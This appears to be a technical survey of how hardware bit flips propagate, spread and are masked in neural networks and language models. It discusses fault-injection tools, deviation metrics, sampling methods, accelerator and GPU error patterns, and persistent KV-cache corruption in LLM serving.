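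On a set of multiple-choice questions, Phi-3.5-mini took 780–840 milliseconds per prompt without LLMFI and 870–920 with it. LLMFI adds time because it runs one additional pass through the model, which separates the first token from the rest of prefill, and checks at each hook whether it is time to inject the fault.

Those times cover only injection. Recording can add far more overhead, mainly in memory. In the largest Llama 3 model, the residual stream after all 126 blocks is about two million numbers per token, or 4 MB at 16 bits each. A 1,000-token prompt would take 4 GB, not counting attention or MLP tensors. Experimenters therefore record selected layers, or run the clean and faulty models side by side and keep only the deviations.

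*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, by Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023), describes a tool that runs the models side by side. Before the experiment starts, the tool generates all the faults and saves the layer, position and bit of each to a file. Afterwards it also saves the original and corrupted values. An engineer who adds a protective measure to a network can then test it on the same faults, so random differences between sets of faults don't affect the comparison.

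Once a language model's faulty run produces a different token from the clean run, the two runs are processing different texts, so later deviations reflect both the original error and ordinary differences in wording. Feeding the clean run's tokens to both runs keeps the traces comparable. A second faulty run that continues from its own tokens shows the output a user would have received.

### One small network, three outcomes

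A network with two inputs, two hidden values and two classes is small enough to trace by hand. The input is (1, 2), and the first layer has the weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1):

$$1 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 3, \qquad 1 \times 1 + (-1) \times 2 = -1$$

ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). The output layer has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1):

$$1 \times 3 + 0 \times 0 = 3, \qquad 0.5 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 = 1.5$$

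The logits are (3, 1.5), so the network chooses class A, with a softmax probability of 82%. Three different bit flips lead to three different outcomes:

| Run | First layer | After ReLU | Logits | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (3, 1.5) | A |
| Mantissa flip turns −1 into −1.5 | (3, −1.5) | (3, 0) | (3, 1.5) | A |
| Sign flip turns −1 into 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 2.5) | A |
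| Exponent flip turns the stored 0 into 2 | (3, −1) | (3, 2) | (3, 3.5) | B |

The mantissa flip disappears at ReLU, which replaces −1 and −1.5 alike with zero. From there on the two runs are identical.

The sign flip reaches the output, where it raises the second logit by 1 and lowers the probability of class A to 62%, but the predicted class is still A. A test that checked only the predicted class would count this fault as harmless, although it removed most of class A's lead.

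The exponent flip changes the zero that ReLU has just stored. All the bits of zero are 0, and setting the top exponent bit gives exactly 2 in float16, bfloat16 and float32. The second logit rises by 2, more than the lead of 1.5, so the network predicts class B.

The sign flip and the exponent flip each change a value by 2, but only the exponent flip changes the class, because the sign flip comes before ReLU, which removes half of the change. The outcome also depends on the input, since the sign flip would have changed the class too if the top class's lead in the clean run had been less than 1.

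### Measuring a deviation

The simplest measure is the number of elements that differ between the clean and faulty tensors. It shows how far an error has spread, but it gives a change in the last decimal place the same weight as a jump to 10³⁸.

Euclidean distance instead measures the size of the change, as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It equals 2 for both the sign flip and the exponent flip at the point of injection. Distances from different layers are hard to compare, because a distance of 2 is large for a tensor of small numbers but trivial for a tensor of large ones.

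The relative L2 deviation corrects for scale by dividing by the length of the clean tensor. Xia and colleagues use it to follow errors through a transformer:

$$R_x = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{fault}} - x_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2}{\lVert x_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2}$$

$R = 1$ means the deviation is as large as the clean tensor. For the exponent flip, $R$ is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 after ReLU and 2/3.35 ≈ 0.60 at the logits. It shrinks slightly, even though the answer becomes wrong, because the clean logit vector is slightly longer than the clean ReLU output.

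Relative L2 deviation, $R$, cannot distinguish one large error from many small ones. For a tensor of 10,000 ones, which has an L2 norm of 100, $R$ is 0.1 whether a single element is off by 10 or every element is off by 0.1.

Experiments on unhealthy training nodes need to distinguish these cases, because a defect may damage a few values badly or many values slightly. Two measures together distinguish them: mismatch frequency, the share of elements that differ from their correct values, and mismatch severity, the size of the error in those elements, usually relative to the correct value. In the example, one case has a frequency of 0.01% and a severity of 10, and the other has a frequency of 100% and a severity of 0.1. Relative severity is undefined when the correct value is zero, which is common after ReLU.

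None of these measures shows the direction of a change. Raising the first logit from 3 to 5 gives the same count, distance and relative deviation as raising the second from 1.5 to 3.5, but only the first change makes the right answer more certain. A trace meant to explain a failure therefore also has to include the outcome, such as the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class.

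### Dependence, change and cause

People may want a trace to show which values depend on the corrupted one, which values changed, or which change made the output wrong. Comparing tensors shows only which values changed.

The program itself determines which values depend on a corrupted one. An analyst starts at the corrupted value and marks every operation that reads it, then every operation that reads those results, and so on. In the small network, both logits depend on the second hidden value, although the first logit multiplies it by zero. A finite error in that value doesn't change the first logit, but if a fault makes the value infinite, the first logit becomes NaN because zero times infinity is NaN.

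Dependence is easiest to follow at the level of single instructions, where each instruction specifies the values it reads. *LLTFI* (Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2022) injects faults at this level. It translates a model into LLVM's intermediate representation, a low-level language that compilers use between source code and machine code. The Dependable Systems Lab's *LLTFI* software saves the output and an execution trace of the clean run, writes trace files for the faulty runs, and can draw the spread of an error as a graph.

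The finer level also changes the results. UBC's project summary, *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults*, compares LLTFI with TensorFI, which corrupts the outputs of whole operations. TensorFI underestimated the reliability of six machine-learning programs by a factor of 3.5 on average. It assumes that every fault reaches an operation's output, and many don't. But LLTFI simulates faults in CPUs, so the factor may be different for GPUs.

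An error can spread only to values that depend on the faulty one. In a transformer, these soon include almost everything computed later, so dependence alone reveals little about a particular fault. It is more useful for ruling out where an error can spread. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so an error at one token cannot affect the tensors of earlier tokens. If a trace shows a deviation there, the runs were not deterministic or something else went wrong.

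To find a cause, the experimenter has to intervene again. In a restoration test, the experimenter repeats the faulty run but, at a chosen point, replaces the wrong tensor with the one saved from the clean run. If the output becomes correct, the damage passed through that tensor. Repeating the test at each layer narrows down the route.

In the small network, restoring the second hidden value after the exponent flip brings back class A. The result can be harder to interpret in larger networks. A failed restoration doesn't show that a tensor was harmless, for two reasons. First, an error may take several routes at once. If a wrong value enters a transformer's residual stream, restoring the output of the next attention layer may not correct the answer, because the error also bypasses that layer. Second, two errors may each be enough to change the answer. If the hidden values (3, 0) became (−3,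 2), the logits would be (−3, 0.5), and restoring either value alone would still leave class B with the higher logit.

The reverse experiment helps here. The experimenter inserts one wrong tensor into an otherwise clean run and checks whether the output fails. In the example with two errors, either wrong value alone would cause a failure.

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) used the simplest form of restoration on two Llama models. Flipping one bit in a stored weight reduced the smaller model's score on a general-knowledge test from 61% to 3.2%. Copying back the clean weight tensor restored the original accuracy in every case. This confirms, as expected, that the flip caused the damage, but it doesn't show the route the error took because it removes the fault itself.

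Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their answers, use the same logic in a method called causal tracing. They disturb part of the prompt until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore one internal tensor at a time to its clean value to see which ones bring the right answer back.

### Predicting the effect without a faulty run

Calculus offers a shortcut for small errors. The Jacobian $J$ of a computation is a table of slopes, in which entry $J_{ij}$ gives the change in output $i$ per unit of change in input $j$. If a fault changes a hidden tensor by $\delta$, the output changes by approximately

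$$\Delta z \approx J\,\delta$$

Multiplying the Jacobians of several layers extends the estimate through all of them. Training software already computes such slopes, and a single backward pass gives the slope of one output with respect to every earlier value. In principle, one fault-free run and a few backward passes could replace thousands of injections.

In the small network, ReLU is flat at −1, so the predicted effect of changing that value is zero. That prediction is correct for the mantissa flip, which leaves the value negative, but wrong for the sign flip, which moves the value past the bend at zero and raises a logit by 1.

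A slope can badly underestimate the effect of flipping an exponent bit. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) calculates a slope for each bit of a float32 number by treating the bit as if it could vary smoothly between 0 and 1. For the top exponent bit, the slope is about 89 times the number. The formula predicts that flipping this bit in 0.5 will add about 44, but the flip actually gives 1.7 × 10³⁸. *ISimDL* uses the slopes only to decide which faults to inject first, so a rough ranking is enough.

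Another approach is to calculate the worst that could happen. A weight matrix $W$ can stretch a deviation by at most a fixed factor, its norm $\lVert W \rVert$, and ReLU never enlarges one. For a plain network of such layers, this gives

$$\lVert \Delta z \rVert \le \lVert W_L \rVert \cdots \lVert W_{k+1} \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

where $k$ is the layer with the fault and $L$ is the last layer. Unlike the estimate from slopes, this bound holds for errors of any size.

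In the small network, a similar calculation for class A's lead guarantees that the answer won't change as long as the hidden values deviate by less than about 1.34. The mantissa flip causes a deviation of 0.5, so it is provably safe. The sign flip also does no harm, but its deviation of 2 is outside the guarantee because the bound is calculated for the least favourable direction and does not include ReLU's removal of half of the change.

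The slack in a worst-case bound multiplies with depth. If each of 32 layers could enlarge a deviation by a factor of 1.5, the bound would exceed 400,000 times the original error, even if most errors faded in practice. The bound also grows in proportion to the error, so after a large flip it would allow an enormous change at the output even where a later normalisation step would shrink the wrong value. Standard attention has no fixed factor that holds for inputs of every size. Worst-case bounds are therefore most useful for small errors in shallow networks, where the slopes also work well.

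A statistical model can be less exact but more useful. *Understanding and Modeling Error Propagation in Programs* (Li, 2019) estimates how likely an error is to survive as it passes through a program's instructions, branches and memory. For ordinary programs, the predicted failure rates came close to those from fault injection and took orders of magnitude less time to compute. But such a model gives the failure rate of a program or an instruction, so an engineer who needs to know what one particular fault did still has to run the program with that fault.

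### Working backwards from a symptom

In a data centre, unlike in an injection experiment, engineers start with a symptom, such as a sudden jump in the loss, and have to find the fault. They don't know where it occurred, so they look for the earliest tensor that differs from a clean run.

Software developers do the same when they debug. *TTrace* (2025) describes how they step through a training program, comparing its intermediate tensors with those of a trusted version, until they find where the two diverge. This is slow, and it can be hard to tell whether a difference comes from a bug, since two correct programs may round differently.

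SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues built at ByteDance, avoids the rounding problem by replaying the same training steps with deterministic settings, so healthy hardware should produce bit-identical results. Its search has two phases.

In the first phase, SDCHunter divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. Large training jobs place consecutive groups of layers, called pipeline stages, on different GPUs. Wherever one stage passes a tensor to the next, SDCHunter computes a hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if any bit of the tensor does. A mismatch between the two halves' hashes points to the group of machines with the fault. If it is unclear which half is wrong, a third copy on spare machines is used to identify it. The training job can then resume without the suspect group.

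The second phase replays the bad step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time with hashes for every layer. The first tensor that differs identifies both the faulty operation and the GPU that ran it. The faulty operation can be far from where the problem was noticed, because the line of code that crashes may be correct and just the first to fail on a wrong value.

Checking everything from the start would take too long. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, hashing only the tensors sent between GPUs added 4.3% to the running time, hashing after every layer added 36.6%, and hashing after every GPU operation added 683.9%. Some defects show up so rarely that a replay already takes hours, and a slowdown that large would turn hours into days. Zheng and colleagues report an overhead of about 3% for SDCHunter's first phase, with measurements ranging from 1.1% to 3.9%.

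Detailed recording can also change how a real fault behaves. When Zheng and colleagues monitored two defective GPUs closely, the GPUs made fewer errors, and NaNs appeared that were absent from the original run. The extra work probably changed the timing inside the chip. Software injection doesn't have this problem, because the injector produces the same wrong value however much the experimenter records.

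Zheng and colleagues also tested SDCHunter on injected faults. It detected 91% of them, on average three steps after they occurred, whereas monitoring the loss detected 16%, after an average of 127 steps. In production it covered all 40 confirmed defective GPUs, but that figure is less informative because it excludes any defective GPUs that no method has found. Engineers can use hashes to tell that two tensors differ, but they still have to save the tensors themselves to measure by how much.

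Faults in stored weights need a somewhat different search, because the wrong value stays in place and affects every input. Karamat and colleagues run the clean and corrupted models on the same text and compare the direction of the hidden vectors after each transformer block. Beforehand, they set a threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the differences between clean runs. The first block whose difference exceeds the threshold contains the fault. They then find the part of that block with the largest deviation and compare its weights with the clean copy. For a model with 16 blocks, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion.

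Karamat and colleagues also have a method for when no clean copy exists. They make one block's contribution to the residual stream slightly stronger or weaker and measure how the loss changes. The loss changes only a little if the block is healthy. If the block is corrupted, strengthening its contribution raises the loss sharply and weakening it lowers the loss. Testing eight settings on each of 32 blocks takes 256 passes through the model, though they suggest that 64 would be enough. The method identified the right block in all eight single-fault tests, four on each model. Switching off the faulty block's contribution then raised the smaller model's score from 3.2% to 51%.

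These were easy cases because Karamat and colleagues chose the bits with an attack method that searches for the most damaging weights. The score of 3.2% is far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. A random flip usually does much less damage. The tracing method that works without a clean copy needs a clear effect on the loss, so it may well miss the subtle faults that are hardest to notice by other means.

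### How many injections are enough

One trace describes one fault on one input. A failure rate requires many injections, and usually far fewer than all the possible ones. If the faults are an independent random sample, the number needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected failure rate, $e$ is the margin of error, and $z$ depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%). The least favourable case is $p = 0.5$. A margin of one percentage point then takes about 9,600 injections at 95% confidence and 16,600 at 99%. The size of the network hardly matters, as long as the number of possible faults is much larger than the sample.

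The number of injections grows quickly when researchers want a separate failure rate for every layer and bit position. Ten layers of float32 numbers give 320 combinations, which would take more than five million injections for a one-point margin at 99% confidence. That margin is also too coarse for rare failures. If 3,000 injections produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

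Testing one flipped weight on 1,000 images gives 1,000 results, but they are not independent because they all come from the same fault. Treating them as 1,000 separate injections understates the margin of error.

Researchers can reduce the number by using what they know about bit flips. The effect of a flip depends on the original value, so *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) divides the values in each layer into ranges within which a given flip has a similar numerical effect. An algorithm finds at most about 15 ranges for each layer and bit, without running the network on corrupted values.

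TreeFI then gives each range $k$ a number of injections in proportion to

$$W_k \sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

where $W_k$ is the share of values in the range and $r_k$ is a risk score between 0 and 1, based on how far the flip moves a typical value. Common ranges get more injections, and so do ranges where the outcome is uncertain. If a flip is almost sure to be harmless or almost sure to do damage, a few tests are enough. The overall failure rate is the average of the rates in the ranges, weighted by $W_k$.

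Bires and colleagues checked this on ResNet8, an image classifier small enough for them to test all 9.4 million possible activation faults. They aimed for an error margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. An established sampling method needed 740,354 injections and a little over seven hours. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, and its estimates stayed within the margin. The largest reduction for activation faults was on a transformer that classifies images, where TreeFI needed 72.1 times fewer injections. For weights, whose values vary less, it needed between 6.4 and 17.9 times fewer.

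The evidence is weaker for the larger models, where Bires and colleagues could not test every fault. They could only compare TreeFI with other sampling methods, and for the transformers they did so on only some of the layers. The risk score is also a guess made in advance, so a range with a badly wrong score could receive too few injections. On ResNet8, 28 of the 88 settings tried missed the target margin somewhere.

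ISimDL, by Colucci and colleagues, instead samples to find harmful faults, for instance to train a network to withstand them, and uses its slopes to choose likely candidates. It was up to 15 times as successful as random choice at picking harmful faults, and up to 60% of its first hundred or so picks were harmful. That percentage doesn't estimate the network's failure rate, because the method favors faults that are likely to be harmful. Estimating the true rate would require giving each result less weight the more likely the method was to choose it, much as TreeFI weights its ranges.

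The margin of error covers only chance variation from sampling faults. Bires and colleagues define the possible faults as all single-bit flips in float32 values and say they are not testing whether real hardware behaves this way. A failure rate can therefore be accurate to within one percentage point for those flips and still be far off for a defective GPU.

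## How one wrong value spreads to others

A trace often begins with one wrong number, but a few operations later thousands may differ from the clean run. The spread of an error is how many values in a tensor are wrong and how they are arranged, such as in a row, a column or a scattered set. Spread does not measure how large the errors are.

The size of an error usually matters more to the final answer than how far it spreads. In the image classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, many faults spread to several places and reached the last layer, but only a small fraction of them changed the top label. Spread determines which tokens, image regions or users an error can affect, and its shape is a clue to where the fault happened.

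The shape depends on which later results use the wrong value:

| Wrong value | Results that can change |
|---|---|
| Input to a matrix multiplication | One row |
| Weight in a matrix multiplication | One column |
| Finished sum in a matrix multiplication | One entry |
| Input to a convolution | A kernel-sized patch in every output channel |
| Weight in a convolution | One whole output channel |
| Input to ReLU or to a residual addition | One entry |
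| Input to a transformer's normalisation | Every entry of that token |
| Query in causal attention | That token |
| Key or value in causal attention | That token and all later ones |

### Matrix multiplication and convolution

When a layer multiplies its inputs $A$ by its weights $W$, each entry of the result $Y = AW$ is

$$y_{ij} = \sum_k a_{ik}\,w_{kj}$$

The input $a_{ik}$ is used to compute every output in row $i$, so an error of $\delta$ in it changes each $y_{ij}$ in that row by $\delta\,w_{kj}$ and leaves the other rows correct. The weight $w_{kj}$ is used to compute every output in column $j$, so an error of $\delta$ there changes each $y_{ij}$ in that column by $a_{ik}\,\delta$. If the fault corrupts a sum after the chip has finished it, only that entry is wrong.

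In a language model, each row of an activation tensor holds one token, and each column holds one feature across all tokens. A wrong input value therefore affects only its own token, however many weight matrices the tensor is multiplied by. A wrong weight corrupts one feature of every token, and the next multiplication spreads the error to all the other features, so two multiplications are enough to corrupt the whole tensor.

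*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) recorded both patterns in a real model. Flipping the top bit of one weight in the matrix that expands the vector in the tenth block's MLP corrupted a full column of that layer's output, and then the entire output of the next layer. Flipping the same bit in one computed output instead corrupted only a single row of the next layer's output, which the following normalisation masked.

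Sun and colleagues use this difference to explain why faults in weights do more harm than faults in computed values. On a set of maths problems, flipping two bits in a weight led to repeated or meaningless text in up to 13.28% of outputs, compared with about 1% for flips in computed values. The spread of errors is probably only part of the reason, because the wrong weight stayed in place for the whole response, while the fault in computed values occurred in one generation step.

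Huang and colleagues compared weight faults with computation faults in Phi-3.5-mini. When the model computes its first output token, it processes only one token, so $A$ has a single row and a wrong weight changes only one output entry. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 85.20 without faults, 84.34 with a weight fault at this stage, and 81.76 with a computation fault. During prefill, when $A$ has many rows, the weight fault lowered the score slightly more than the computation fault did (to 83.82, against 84.08).

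Convolution follows similar rules. With a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one position at a time, each input contributes to nine neighbouring positions in every output channel, so a wrong input produces a 3 × 3 patch of wrong values in each channel. The next such layer widens the patch to 5 × 5, and the one after that to 7 × 7. A wrong weight can change every value in one output channel, because the layer applies that channel's kernel at every position. A fully connected layer spreads either pattern to all its outputs. Li and colleagues give this as one reason why faults in fully connected layers changed the answer more often.

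Engineers can use these limits to repair errors. *FT-CNN* (2020) divides a convolution's inputs and weights into blocks. A fault in the inputs corrupts at most one row of output blocks, and a fault in the weights corrupts at most one column. The method then has to correct only that row or column, using checksums, which are sums over rows and columns computed in two independent ways.

### Normalisation and attention

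ReLU and residual addition treat each entry separately, so they never increase the number of wrong values. Normalisation in a transformer does, because it rescales every entry of a token by a number computed from all of them. A common version divides the vector by its root mean square. For the vector (3, 4, 0, 0), the root mean square is 2.5 and the result is (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). If an error turns the third entry into 12, the root mean square rises to 6.5 and the result becomes (0.46, 0.62, 1.85, 0), so the first two entries are now wrong too. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in image classifiers, uses stored averages after training instead of computing new ones, so a wrong value doesn't spread to other entries.

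Attention is the only step in a transformer block that moves an error from one token to another. For the token at position $i$, each attention head computes

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} p_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the token's query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of a key. Only token $i$ uses $q_i$, so a wrong query affects one position. Token $j$ and all later tokens use $k_j$ and $v_j$, so an error in either can reach all of them. A wrong value vector changes $o_i$ in proportion to the attention weight $p_{ij}$. A wrong key changes the attention weights themselves, and since they must add up to one, a change in one weight changes the others.

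Liang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ATTNChecker*, tested these patterns in four small language models. They injected a single infinity, NaN or extremely large number into one attention tensor at a time, at about 5,000 positions in each. A wrong query stayed in one row through to the output. A wrong key produced a column of wrong scores, and the error covered several rows and columns after softmax. A wrong value vector produced one wrong column, which the output matrix spread more widely. The experiment used only extreme errors, and rounding can hide part of the spread when the error is small.

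Infinity and NaN can also break the rule that an error never reaches earlier tokens. Some software computes attention between all pairs of tokens and gives the forbidden pairs a weight of zero. This removes a finite error, but zero times infinity is NaN, so an infinity in a later token's value vector can corrupt earlier tokens.

### From one entry to every later token

Together, these rules show how far an error can spread within one transformer block. Suppose that one entry of the residual stream is wrong at token 100 of a 1,000-token prompt:

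1. The normalisation before attention changes all the entries of token 100.
2. The query, key and value matrices mix those entries, so token 100 now has wrong queries, keys and values in every head.
3. Tokens 101 to 1,000 use the wrong keys and values, so their attention outputs are wrong too.
4. The output matrix mixes the heads, and the residual addition writes the result into every entry of tokens 100 to 1,000.

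In the largest Llama 3 model, which has 16,384 entries per token, one wrong number can become up to 14.8 million wrong numbers after a single block. If a later token gives token 100 almost no attention, the change may be too small to survive rounding.

A block's MLP handles each token separately, so an error there stays with its token until the next block's attention spreads it to other tokens. No attention follows the last block's MLP, and the model uses only the final token's vector to choose the next word. An error in that MLP at any earlier token of the prompt therefore has no effect on the generated text.

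In a mixture of experts, a wrong weight in one expert at first affects only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. Sun and colleagues tested a model that uses two of eight experts for each token, so a faulty expert receives about a quarter of the tokens. Attention in later blocks then carries the error to other tokens, where it can also change which experts the router chooses.

### Data reuse in accelerators

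A model's equations show which results depend on a value, but the chip may use a corrupted copy of that value for only some of them. Accelerators save time and energy by keeping copies of weights and inputs in small buffers close to the arithmetic units. A fault in a buffer affects every operation that reads the corrupted copy. In NVDLA, for example, one wrong input can corrupt 16 outputs.

Li and colleagues studied this in a simulation of Eyeriss, a research accelerator with separate buffers for weights, inputs and partial sums in each processing unit, plus a large global buffer. They injected 3,000 random bit flips into each kind of buffer and counted how often the top label changed:

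| Buffer | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global buffer | 69.70% | 0.16% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Weights | 66.37% | 3.17% | 2.87% | 4.13% |
| Inputs | 70.90% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Partial sums | 27.98% | 0.06% | 0.17% | 0.00% |

In the three larger networks, only the weight buffers stand out. The other percentages correspond to at most five of the 3,000 faults, so the differences between them mean little. Eyeriss uses each stored input for only one row of the output and each partial sum for only the next addition, which fits the low figures for inputs and partial sums. However, reuse may not explain the whole gap, because the chip multiplies a wrong weight by its inputs before adding the product to the total, which can also enlarge the error.

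For NiN, Li and colleagues calculated 3.9 failures per billion hours from the weight buffers and 0.004 from the arithmetic circuits. Part of this nearly thousandfold difference comes from the larger number of bits in the buffers.

### Systolic arrays

Google's TPU multiplies matrices in a systolic array, a grid of units that pass numbers to their neighbours on each clock cycle. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) describes a design in which the chip first loads one weight into each unit. Inputs then enter from the left and move one column to the right per cycle. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the total from the unit above, and sends the new total down. The total at the bottom of a column is one output.

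The pattern of errors from a faulty unit depends on which part of the unit is defective. According to *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024), a fault in the weight register or in the link to the unit below corrupts only that unit's column, while a fault in the link to the unit on the right sends a wrong input to all the columns beyond it. In a TPU with 256 columns, one bad link near the left edge can therefore corrupt 255 outputs.

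*FLARE* (2026) models a defective weight register as a constant error $e$ added to the weight, which makes the column's output wrong by $e$ times the input to that unit. With one stuck bit, $e$ is zero if the weight already had that bit value, and otherwise plus or minus a power of two. Because the error is this regular, a single round of chosen test inputs can identify the faulty unit, provided that no column contains more than one.

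The faulty unit can even corrupt a layer that doesn't use it. Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues, in *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, analysed a unit with one bit of its running total stuck at 1. When idle, the unit outputs that bit's value on every cycle instead of zero. These values move down the column and add to the totals of the working units below.

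Since the array computes one layer after another, a permanent fault also affects the computation repeatedly. *Monitor Placement for Fault Localization in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2023) points out that different layers pass through the same faulty units. The fault also recurs within a large layer. If a layer has 1,024 outputs and the array has 256 columns, the chip computes the layer in parts, and each column produces four of the outputs. One bad weight register can then corrupt four outputs spaced 256 apart, a pattern that the layer's equations alone don't explain.

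How work is divided among computing units can completely change which values a defective unit corrupts. *FAT* (2020) explains that if each unit computes a whole output channel of an image classifier, a defective unit corrupts that channel. If each unit instead computes one pixel position for all channels, the same defect corrupts that pixel in every channel.

### Regular patterns on GPUs

GPUs also share circuits between many results, though on a less fixed schedule. An Nvidia GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and each thread typically computes a few of the outputs. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults at the gate level. They numbered the output addresses from 0 to 31 within each group of 32 and found that wrong values recurred at regular distances of 16, 8, 4 or 2, depending on the faulty unit. With a distance of 16, for example, an error at address 3 tends to come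 with another at address 19.

Faults in the matrix-multiplication units produced wrong outputs at a distance of 16 from each other. For faults in the ordinary arithmetic units, the distance was 4 for float32 numbers. Tung and colleagues suggest that outputs at these distances share a path through the chip. The distances could help engineers locate a defect, though they may differ in other GPU models.

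Transient faults can also spread across a warp. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed two generations of GPUs to neutron beams while the GPUs ran matrix multiplications and image-recognition networks. A single particle could corrupt several threads and output elements. Error-correcting memory cut the overall error rate about tenfold, but it did not prevent multiple errors from unprotected units such as the scheduler, where one fault can affect all 32 threads of a warp.

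They then tried to reproduce the beam results in software. When they replaced the results of a whole warp with zeros or random values, among other faults, the object detector YOLOv3 missed or misidentified objects about as often as it had under the beam. With single-bit flips, the rate was 8.66 times lower. This supports injecting realistic fault patterns, but it doesn't isolate the effect of spread, because random values can also introduce much larger errors than single-bit flips. The software tests also used only images on which the beam had caused serious errors, so the close match may be partly luck.

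### Errors that stay in the KV cache

During text generation, an error can spread to later steps as well as across a tensor. The model reads the KV cache at every later step, so a brief fault that corrupts the cache can affect the response long after the circuit is working correctly again. In training, an error can also spread between machines through the gradients.

A fault during a decode step can affect later tokens even if the model outputs the right current token. The fault leaves the current token's residual stream wrong in all later blocks, and each of these blocks saves keys and values computed from that stream. Later tokens will then read these wrong entries. Only a fault after the last block has computed its keys and values leaves the cache intact. Huang and colleagues' claim that, apart from damage to the cache during prefill, a computation fault has no further effect unless it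 changes the current token therefore seems too strong.

Huang and colleagues also flipped bits directly in the cache and concluded that it is more resilient than the weights. The way faults spread makes this plausible, since a cached number belongs to one token in one layer, while the model uses most weights for every token. But the evidence from Phi is weak. Its average score on ARC fell from 85.20 to 84.16 for faults in keys and 84.28 for faults in values. Weight faults during prefill gave 83.82, less than half a point below either cache result.

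Scores differed greatly between layers, which the averages do not show. The score was 82.50 for faults in layer 8 and 73.33 for faults in layer 9. Huang and colleagues suspect that some layers store more important context, but they did not test this. These scores correspond to 99 and 88 correct answers out of 120, so the sample may have been small, in which case chance could explain part of the gap.

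### One cached error, many users

A cached error can also affect other people's conversations. Many requests to a language-model service begin with the same text, such as the operator's standing instructions. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, computes the keys and values for this shared prefix once and keeps a single copy for all requests. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) tested the effect of flipping one bit in that copy.

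The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and a shared prefix of about 103 tokens. Each trial flipped one bit of a randomly chosen number in the cached values and compared the responses with those from a clean run. Sixty trials without a fault reproduced the clean text exactly, so the noise floor was zero. The main experiment had 2,400 trials, 150 for each of the 16 bit positions in bfloat16.

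Flips at 13 of the 16 bit positions almost always left the responses coherent, but altered between 20% and 50% of them, depending on the position. In one altered answer, an example of a chemical element changed from helium to oxygen. The other three positions, all high exponent bits, produced nearly all the cases of meaningless or repetitive text. The top exponent bit alone accounted for 127 of the 176 cases.

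These figures measure changes in wording, not mistakes. Oxygen and helium are equally good examples of an element, and Yamamoto and Matsuura did not check whether the altered answers were less accurate. The experiment does show that a user may see no sign of the fault in the text alone.

The error affected only requests that used the damaged prefix. In 120 further trials, a second group of requests ran at the same time with a different prefix, and none of their responses changed. The spread rules predict this because the second group's computation never used the wrong number. A corrupted weight, by contrast, could affect both groups.

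The error also didn't fade. In each of 240 runs across two models, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped one bit and then sent 100 requests one after another. The share of altered responses showed no significant decline, and the damaged block was still in the cache at every check. Each error was followed for only 100 requests, but there is no obvious reason for it to fade later, because the stored number stays the same until vLLM deletes or replaces the block.

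Yamamoto and Matsuura present the fault as a possible attack in which someone sharing the GPU flips bits by rapidly accessing nearby memory cells. They assume the attacker can flip any single bit in the cached values, which nobody has demonstrated for a shared prefix. The vLLM developers declined a proposed fix because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. The measurements also apply to accidental bit flips, but they don't measure how often such flips occur.

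The proposed fix computes a hash of each shared block when the block is complete and checks it every time a new request uses the block. If the hash no longer matches, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 injected flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 clean requests. It had no measurable effect on speed on the test machine, where the CPU and GPU share a single memory. On most servers, every check would have to copy about 2.25 MiB per block from the GPU.

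A bit can still flip after the check but before the GPU reads the block. Like error-correcting memory, the hash also misses errors that arise before the values are stored. A single transient fault while the model processes the prefix could therefore alter responses for every user of that prefix, without failing any check, until the block leaves the cache.

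## How a wrong value is masked

An error can spread to millions of values and still leave the output unchanged. When Chai and colleagues flipped one random bit per run in six small language models, about 78% of the runs gave the same output as the fault-free run. The rest crashed or produced at least one different token.

Masking happens in three ways, and each leaves a different trace:

- The network discards the wrong value or never uses it. From then on, the faulty run matches the clean run bit for bit.
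- The error shrinks until it makes no difference. The deviation falls from layer to layer, and rounding may finally remove it.
- The error reaches the logits but doesn't change which one is highest. The trace still shows a deviation at the output, although the answer is the same.

### Discarded values

ReLU removes an error completely only if neither the correct value nor the wrong one is positive. Otherwise some or all of the error gets through:

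| Correct value | Wrong value | Deviation before ReLU | Deviation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1,000 | 999 | 0 |
| 3 | −1,000 | 1,003 | 3 |
| −1 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 997 | 997 |

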